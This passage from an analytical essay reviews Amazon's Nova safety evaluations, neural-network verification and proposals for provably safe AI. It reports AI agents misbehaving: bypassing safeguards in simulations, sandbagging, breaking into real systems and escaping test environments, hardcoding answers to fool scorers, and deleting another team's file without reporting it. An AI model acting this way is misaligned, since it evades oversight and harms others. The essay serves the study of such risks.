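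The results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons don't establish that Amazon's safety systems are effective, although Krishna and colleagues write that they confirm it. The model may have given little help because filters stopped it or because it didn't know enough, and only the first explanation would be evidence that the filters work. Comparing the results with the filters switched off would distinguish between the two explanations.

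In another test, Lite had to recognise 105 chemicals from images of their structure and decide whether a question about them was safe to answer. Its accuracy was between Pro's and Premier's, and Amazon judged it more cautious than Premier about dangerous questions.

### Hacking

Amazon tested practical hacking skill with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a program or website to find a hidden string of text. Premier answered more questions about security than Pro but did not solve more challenges. Lite improved on Pro's result by 7.5%, mainly on easy challenges. If Amazon means percentage points, Lite solved three more challenges than Pro.

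In one of them, somebody had encrypted a message badly with RSA, a widely used method. RSA has a public number $n$, normally the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. Anyone who knows

$$\varphi(n) = (p-1)(q-1)$$

can calculate the private key, but finding it normally requires factoring $n$, which is impractical when the primes are large. In this challenge $n$ was itself a prime, so $\varphi(n)$ was simply $n-1$. Lite noticed the mistake, calculated the key and decrypted the message. In other challenges, it needed step-by-step guidance or identified a weakness without managing to exploit it.

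Premier's failures are harder to interpret because its content filters were on for at least some of the tests. In one challenge, the model planned an attack that would have made a program run unauthorised commands, but a filter stopped it before it could write the final code. Although this is useful evidence about the filter, it is poor evidence about the most Premier could do, which the framework's maximal capability evaluation should measure.

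Both reports also tend to treat a model's failure to complete an attack as a sign of safety. When Premier outlined an attack and didn't finish it, Krishna and colleagues suggested that its safety training was "likely" the reason. A simpler explanation is that the model lacked the skill. In one challenge, Lite gave the length of a piece of data as 4 bytes instead of 8 and never found the flag. A more skilled model wouldn't make that mistake. Safety that depends on a lack of skill would disappear as later models improved, even if their safeguards stayed the same.

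Amazon's own security staff did the human testing of Premier. They tried to get it to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious, since-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source software. The staff concluded that the model's refusals and filters were adequate, but the report contains no success rates.

The team tested Lite on Hack The Box, a training service with simulated company networks. An agent running on Lite first worked alone, then with extra information about the tasks it had failed, and finally with a person's help. Some challenges were private, so Lite could not have learned their solutions during training. The team found a marginal improvement in tests of cloud security, within 10% of a human baseline, and concluded that Lite was below the threshold. The team doesn't say how it calculated the baseline or how many networks the agent broke into.

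The Lite report also states the threshold in two ways. In one place, the model must enable a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, while elsewhere the person is moderately skilled, as in the framework. A beginner needs far more help than someone with a degree-level understanding of hacking, so a model could stay below the first threshold but cross the second. The report's final judgement uses the framework's version, but a safety document should define the threshold only one way.

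### AI research

Both models attempted tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. In each task, the agent receives code, limited computing power and a goal, then works alone.

In one task, the agent had to repair a language model's damaged embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers. Premier worked out much of the model's structure from a series of error messages but submitted a version that crashed. Lite also failed, after trying to copy the layer from a smaller model without checking that the sizes matched. Another task was to make a training program run faster without changing its result, which Lite eventually did through trial and error. In a third, the agent had to build a language model from a short list of permitted operations. Premier produced a working one, while Lite kept adjusting the design and overlooked the need to train it.

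This is convincing evidence that neither model could fully automate AI research. That threshold is so high that failures on individual engineering tasks are enough to show that a model doesn't meet it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached the same conclusion both times. For Premier, it examined full records of six tasks, rescored the solutions by hand, and found that each either didn't work or was materially worse than a reference solution. For Lite, METR relied mainly on records and scores that Amazon had chosen to share. Amazon also gave it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation and to set an upper limit on how long the company might use the model internally before release. The information about internal use partly covers what the framework's promise about deployment leaves out.

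METR's statement is narrower than Amazon's summary of it. Both reports claim that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. The reports also say that METR assessed only AI research and Nemesys assessed only weapons, and they name no outside reviewer for hacking. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have judged either model as a whole.

### Deception, sabotage and awareness of being tested

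A model can stay below all three thresholds and still mislead its users or get around its instructions. The Premier report has some evidence on this from simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research project. One AI system generated the scenarios, and others scored the behaviour on a five-point scale from clearly unsafe to clearly safe, checking for dangerous use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards, and disregard for the rules of the simulation.

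| Share flagged for review | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agents | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios, out of 100 | 33% | 56% |

The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues attribute it to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions, and add that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. But the thresholds concern weapons, hacking and automated research, so an agent could bypass a safeguard in every scenario without crossing one. The report gives no examples of the flagged behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it was mostly harmless and flagged by oversensitive AI judges, or was the most worrying finding in the document.

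METR saw no early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) in scenarios of this kind. However, Premier's filters were on during these trials, and METR recommended repeating some of them without safeguards to rule out misleading results from "sandbagging", which usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability.

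The Lite report mentions "multi-agent stress tests" in its introduction but includes no results from them, and it reports no tests for deception or sabotage. Amazon disclosed less on this subject for the newer model than for the older one. The report also does not mention whether anyone repeated METR's trials with the filters off.

Neither report covers whether the models can tell when they are being tested. If a model can tell, it may behave better during tests, and good results would then be weak evidence of how it treats customers. Researchers can check whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in obvious and realistic tests. Leaving this out matters more for strong models, which are more likely to recognise an artificial scenario.

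Amazon got the results in both reports by counting correct answers, having experts or other models grade the rest, and asking people for a judgement. None of the results comes from automated reasoning, and neither report contains a theorem about Nova.

### From Nova to Ergo

Each report covers one model at one point in time. Customers can use Premier as a "teacher", training customised versions of smaller Nova models on its answers, but the evaluation of Premier doesn't cover those versions. The January evaluation covers only Nova 2 Lite. According to Amazon's technical report, the Nova 2 family also includes a Pro model, an Omni model that also generates images, and a speech model called Sonic. Krishna and colleagues promise reports on other models as they become generally available. They also treat the Lite results as indicative for Nova Act, an agent that operates websites and runs on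 a custom version of Lite. That is reasonable for knowledge of chemistry, but customisation can change what an agent does with its tools.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family, including Premier, to concentrate on one new frontier model due in the autumn. A month earlier, according to Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, Peter DeSantis had said that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier". This matters for interpreting the favourable evaluations, because less capable models are less likely to cross a capability threshold, whatever the quality of the company's safety work.

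On 1 December 2026, Amazon introduced Ergo, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that DeSantis described Ergo as close to the latest closed models and ahead of the best ones from a few months earlier. In one demonstration, Amazon had Ergo write a complete chess program, including a computer opponent, from a 31-word prompt. If DeSantis is right, Premier's and Lite's distance from the thresholds is very weak evidence about Ergo's.

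Ergo also has open weights. Its licence allows organisations to run the model on their own hardware, modify it, train it further and pass it on, subject to an acceptable use policy. Releasing the weights removes many of the safeguards on which the Nova reports rely. Amazon could strengthen the filters on its own servers when Nemesys found that Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, but it can't do that for a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer. The framework's security measures are also partly meant to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights, which serves little purpose once anyone can download them.

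The remaining safeguards are in the model itself. The framework mentions removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and making it resist attempts to undo that training. An evaluation of an open-weight model therefore needs to test it without filters and after determined attempts to retrain it. The framework commits Amazon to publish information about its safety evaluation for each frontier launch. For Ergo, results from those two tests would be the most useful, because Amazon can't recall the weights if it later finds a problem.

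### Logic, training and testing in Amazon's publications

Amazon's executives talk so much about mathematical proof that one might think the company publishes logic instead of alignment research. Its papers and reports from 2025 and 2026 are more varied than that:

| Kind of work | Examples | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Logic around a model | An and colleagues; Acar and Goldweber | Checking answers against rules, and translating rules into logic |
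| Training with logical feedback | Feng and colleagues; Singh and colleagues | Training models on reasoning that passed a check, or to recognise bad translations |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Krishna and colleagues on Premier; Krishna and colleagues on Lite | Weapons, hacking and AI research |

Other work covers how to organise safety tests. In *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues describe a collaboration between the Nova team and Chatterbox Labs, an outside company. They are concerned that developers often lack proper tools for testing safety or prioritise performance. Testing each version during development, not just the finished model, lets a team find problems while it can still change the training.

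Amazon also uses standard alignment methods on its own models. *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards based on human feedback. According to the framework, Amazon also funds university research on alignment techniques, including through a centre at the University of Southern California and a programme with MIT.

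Amazon does shape its models' behaviour, so the usual description is wrong if it means otherwise. It is more accurate about what the published work investigates. These documents describe how Amazon trains a model to behave well and what the model can do. They contain very little about whether the training gave the model the intended aims or only taught it to produce answers that graders rate highly. The Premier simulations come closest to addressing that question, and Amazon reported them in a few paragraphs.

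A list of publications is also weak evidence about what a company does. Amazon developed its multi-agent simulations internally and has described them only briefly, so it does some safety work that it doesn't publish in full. It may have tested its models for deception and kept the results private, for instance to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself. Amazon also doesn't necessarily use the methods it publishes. An internship project such as VeriCoT may never influence a product. Counting papers would mostly measure what researchers wanted to publish and what their managers allowed.

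### Outside assessments and public commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares Amazon's framework with those of 11 other developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR looks for shared components, such as thresholds at which a capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Amazon's framework has such thresholds, so its basic approach is in line with the rest of the industry. The comparison describes what the policies contain, so a company's inclusion doesn't show that it follows its policy or has set its thresholds at the right level.

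METR gave Amazon feedback on the framework and then assessed two models against it, so an evaluator that had no part in writing the framework would be better placed to judge whether the thresholds are too high. METR's technical judgements may well be sound, and its recommendation to test Premier without filters suggests it was willing to criticise.

The *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) applies a different standard, scoring what the company discloses, one item at a time. Amazon received a point for stating how it acquires training data, which includes licensing, crawling the web, generating data with models, and paying or asking people to create it. The criterion is whether the developer "clearly states" its methods, so a company could earn the point with a clear account of poor practices. A transparency score is useful for showing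 how much outsiders can learn about a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies describe their own risk management. When asked how it defines and classifies risks, Amazon refers readers to its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The reporting makes Amazon's commitments easier to find and compare, but it adds no independent evidence that Amazon keeps them.

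Amazon became more vocal about AI safety in the autumn of 2026. In September, it publicly called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later, Matt Garman argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and encouraged companies to be bold in deploying AI (Moore, *'Get the foundation right'*, 2026). Amazon's own framework combines good foundations with a brake of sorts, since it commits the company to hold back a model whose risks it cannot adequately reduce. Neither Nova report describes a case in which Amazon had to do so. The commitment would really be tested if a commercially important model crossed a threshold and the safeguards didn't work well enough, because the executives who wanted to sell the model would then have to decide against releasing it.

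## Whether proof can reach the model itself

Amazon's evidence about its Nova models comes from tests, while its proofs concern answers, permissions and programs. Some researchers think proof can go much further and make even very powerful AI safe. Whether they are right depends partly on what "provably safe" means, because people use the term for several different guarantees.

### Four kinds of guarantee

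| What the guarantee is about | What somebody would have to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One output | This answer follows from these premises and rules | ARc finds an answer about parental leave Valid |
| Every permitted action | No sequence of calls that the rules allow breaks a stated property | Greenlight finds no way for an agent to email out customer data |
| A network's response to a defined set of inputs | Every input in the set leads to an output with a stated property | No small change to a photograph alters its classification |
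| What a model will try to do | The model pursues only acceptable aims in every situation | None so far |

A guarantee about one output is useful even if the model is unreliable. *Position* illustrates this with Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network from 2019, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer given digits. These averages don't show whether a particular solution is right, but a short program can check any finished grid and would catch every wrong solution in either group.

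A guarantee about every permitted action also covers calls that the agent has not yet made. But it depends only on the rules and the tools, so it would still hold if the model chose its calls at random.

Amazon's tools address only these two kinds. ARc and VeriCoT check a model's outputs, as do Lean proofs about programs that a model wrote. AgentCore Policy and Greenlight limit actions. None of these tools proves anything about how a neural network responds to its inputs or what it is disposed to do.

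### What neural-network verification proves

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results and applies simple functions. A solver can therefore reason about a network much as it reasons about a refund rule.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two properties that researchers often try to prove. One is fairness, in the sense that changing only a person's sex or race never changes the output. The other is robustness. Let $f$ be a network that classifies images, $x^*$ a particular image and $d$ a measure of how much two images differ. The network is robust at $x^*$ if, for every image $x$,

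$$d(x^*, x) \leq \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x^*).$$

In words, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the classification.

A toy network shows how a verifier can prove this. Its input is a single number $x$, the brightness of an image, and it has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5).$$

The network outputs "stop sign" if $h_1 - h_2 > 0.2$. Suppose an image has brightness 0.6, and we want to prove that no brightness change of up to 0.2 alters the output. The brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.3. The difference is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, but this bound is below 0.2, so it doesn't prove that the output stays the same.

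This bound is too cautious, because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no single brightness produces both. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range in two. The difference is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 between 0.6 and 0.8. Both exceed 0.2, so the network outputs "stop sign" for every brightness in the range.

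The best verifiers combine this kind of splitting with tighter bounds. Large networks are hard to verify because each neuron of this type outputs either zero or a positive number, so $n$ undecided neurons can create up to $2^n$ cases.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 30 sets for 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. That year's winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

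The largest network in 2026 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It came with only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to a single pixel. This problem set dates from 2022, and the 2025 competition apparently used it too, so the maximum network size doesn't seem to have grown lately.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The set designed for them contains two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Both are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Some other sets include larger networks with transformer parts, but these networks take only four or five numbers as input. Qwen2.5-7B, the small language model that Feng and colleagues trained with VeriCoT's verdicts, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as either classifier. Work on language models has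 begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models.

One set of problems in the competition already involves language. Some of them concern chatbots, which have to recognise when a user asks whether they are human. The researchers took sentences that ask this, generated misspelt and reworded versions, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier, with roughly 4,000 parameters, recognises every point in the smallest box around a sentence's versions. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a wording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the far larger language model that converts the sentences into numbers.

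Verifiers can make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does.

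### Why "harmless" and "honest" have no such formula

Faster computers and better methods may gradually overcome the limits on size, but it is less clear how to express the properties that matter most as formulas.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must slow down when a stop sign appears. To state this rule in terms of pixels, one would have to define every position, angle and shape in which a stop sign can appear. Anyone who could do that, they point out, wouldn't need machine learning to recognise stop signs. They suggest training a second network, $g$, to recognise the signs and then proving, for every image $x$,

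$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

This is a clever way around the problem, but the proof is only as reliable as $g$. If $g$ fails to recognise a sign with a sticker on it, the car can drive past the sign without violating the formula.

One could do the same for a chatbot, with $g$ trained to recognise harmful text. A proof that the chatbot never writes anything $g$ flags would still leave it able to write harmful text that $g$ misses. Harm also depends on facts outside the text. An explanation of which cleaning products release toxic gas when mixed protects most readers but could help a few poison someone.

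Honesty is even harder to express as a formula. If a chatbot tells an employee that the notice period is 14 days when it is 30, the statement is false, but it is dishonest only if the model had the right figure and gave the wrong one to mislead. The formula would therefore need variables for what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can yet read either reliably from a model's parameters.

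The concept of robustness doesn't transfer well to language, because adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while changing a photograph slightly leaves its content the same.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a bold case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match human experts at practically any task. Tests are a poor defence against a system much cleverer than its testers, because it may find a loophole they never tried. But no system can do what is mathematically impossible. And because a small, trusted checker such as Lean's kernel can verify a proof, people could let a powerful AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof of its safety.

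Tegmark and Omohundro don't rely on verifying huge networks directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Software extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, which the researchers proved correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Replacing the network with the code avoids the limits on size, but the proof depended on an exact definition of addition, and harmlessness has no such definition.

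David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with Tegmark and Omohundro among them. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

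The guarantee can allow for some risk. If $W$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the AI's way of choosing actions and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable risk, the verifier might have to prove

$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \leq \delta.$$

Greenlight resembles a small version of this design. Its world model describes an agent's tools, its specification might be that no customer data leaves the company, and its verifier is a solver. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the approach to physical and social systems.

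The case is most convincing for narrow targets. Examples from this line of work include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Such limits would hold regardless of the AI's goals, so nobody would have to define good intentions.

Tegmark also wants governments to ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban the sale of drugs without such bounds. This comparison supports requiring evidence weaker than proof, because drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, which are a form of testing.

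### Andrew Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this programme won't produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. (He is not Frank Dickson, the analyst who reviewed Greenlight.) His five objections concern the world model, the kinds of harm it must cover, the data it needs, the help AI can give, and the link between a proof and a real machine.

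The basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's own software would not make it fail on the way to Mars. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

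Dalrymple and colleagues can accept this, since their guarantee is explicitly relative to a world model. The dispute is over how accurate such a model can be. Andrew Dickson points out that the makers of self-driving cars, with lives and a lot of money at stake, still can't prove that their cars won't crash.

Biology and society are much harder to model than roads. Andrew Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation might be even harder to model, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

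A critical reply published with the essay calls this a straw man because the proposals address narrower questions. Engineers don't need to simulate a human body to prove that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is a good answer for known pathogens, but a newly designed one wouldn't be on the list. The essay's objection also still applies to a more ambitious goal it quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues, which is to prove that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

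Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Andrew Dickson cites a project at Google that took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Modelers could assume the worst about whatever nobody has measured, as engineers do when they design bridges, but assuming the worst about every reader's state of mind would probably mean forbidding a chatbot from writing anything.

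Andrew Dickson expected that AI would help prove theorems but would not help build the models and specifications, at least until superintelligence. The help with proofs has arrived quickly, but it has not produced a formal definition of harm. Anthropic reported that Claude has proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, to build a neural-network verifier in two months, and it finished second in the 2026 competition.

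The forecast about modelling is more doubtful. Its argument is that human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so adding more experts, even artificial ones, may not change much. But a company could run thousands of copies of an expert-level AI day and night, and nobody knows how much that would speed up biology. Supporters of the programme concede that the fact that such proofs are rare today is some evidence that they are difficult, but argue that attackers will soon be much more powerful and that AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics.

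The final objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of you is the one the proof describes. The problem is worse for a chatbot on somebody else's server. Supporters propose hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, so that the machine could no longer be identified as genuine. This might reduce the need for inspections, but buyers would still have to trust whoever made and installed the hardware. Amazon's customers are in a similar position because they can't inspect the servers that run their gateway.

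Andrew Dickson's case is strong against proofs about human bodies and minds but weaker against limits on computers, which already follow exact rules. He also tends to treat the programme as promising zero failures, although a proved risk of one in a million would be extremely valuable if the world model were accurate.

### Security tests with a connection to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet.

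Solvers could help with the connection by checking whether any path leads from a test machine to the internet. AWS has used them for years to answer the same kind of question, whether a stranger can read a stored file. The solver would have to examine the actual settings, because a proof about the network the testers had planned would have missed the mistake. A proof about settings also assumes that the software enforcing them works. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If they escaped through a flaw in the isolation software, correct settings would not have stopped them.

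Anthropic concluded that the models themselves had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A solver can't check for this, because there is no formula for "gives enough weight to the evidence". The right weight depends on what the model has found and how much damage it could do if it were wrong.

Complete isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but the models would still have had the same tendency. It might also have gone unnoticed, because a model in a truly isolated test is supposed to attack the target. It would then have appeared later, perhaps in a job where the agent needed internet access and no proof of isolation was possible.

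### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests a broader sample of bad behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, according to Faisal. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

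Faisal describes three kinds of cheating. An agent may cross a boundary, tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose.

Rules on tool calls work best at stopping a model from crossing boundaries that somebody has written down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A gateway can refuse an explicitly prohibited call every time.

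A gateway can also stop an agent from changing the files that contain the scoring program, but an agent can fool a scorer without touching it. If a scorer tests a sorting program on three lists, for example, the agent could write a program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers. Every call the agent made would be an ordinary edit to a file it is allowed to edit. The gateway receives the calls but has no record of what the task was meant to achieve.

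Shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task are hard to exclude in advance. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, which stores compiled software for several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting this. The company could forbid agents to delete any file opened in the past week, if the gateway has access to that information. But someone has to think of this rule first, and an agent could still delete a file that another team needs once a month.

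*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests whether warnings in a prompt also reduce kinds of cheating that the warnings don't mention. A model may generalise from a warning, or from its training, to a situation that nobody described, which a rule in a gateway can't do.

Gray Swan's overall rates combine all three kinds of cheating, so they don't show how much of it a gateway would have prevented. But all the models faced the same scenarios, so most of the gap between the 0.8% and 62.8% rates presumably comes from the models themselves and how their developers trained them. Faisal quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, as saying, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

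### Complement or substitute

Guardrails with proofs can complement alignment research. Methods for training and testing models are imperfect, and a spending limit reduces the damage when they fail. *Position* recommends symbolic checks where people can specify the constraints, checking takes much less work than solving the problem, and violations have serious consequences. A limit on refunds meets all three conditions, but people can't specify "act in the customer's interest" as a constraint, so the model has to learn that in training.

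A gateway could also help alignment researchers, because its log records the calls it refused. If an agent keeps requesting files it has no permission to open, the log is evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The researchers would still have to find out why, and a model that expected the refusals might not make the requests.

The worry about substitution is mostly about money and attention. A company can sell a gateway, but evidence that its model has bad tendencies may only delay a launch. Managers who hear that enforcement is "100 percent" may give an agent wider powers, or accept a model that cheats more often, and so lose some of the safety they paid for. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but argues that this does not replace work on AI safety. Andrew Dickson similarly wants engineers to keep verifying code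 but look elsewhere for protection against the most serious threats.

There appears to be no published evidence that work on guardrails has reduced alignment research, at Amazon or elsewhere. The two fields need different skills, so a logician who stopped working on Cedar would not necessarily start studying what models are disposed to do. Budgets and executives' time are easier to shift between the fields than specialists are. The gaps in Amazon's Nova reports don't establish that work on logic replaced work on deception. Buyers have more direct control over the risk, since they can ask how often a model attempts forbidden actions without a gateway to stop it.
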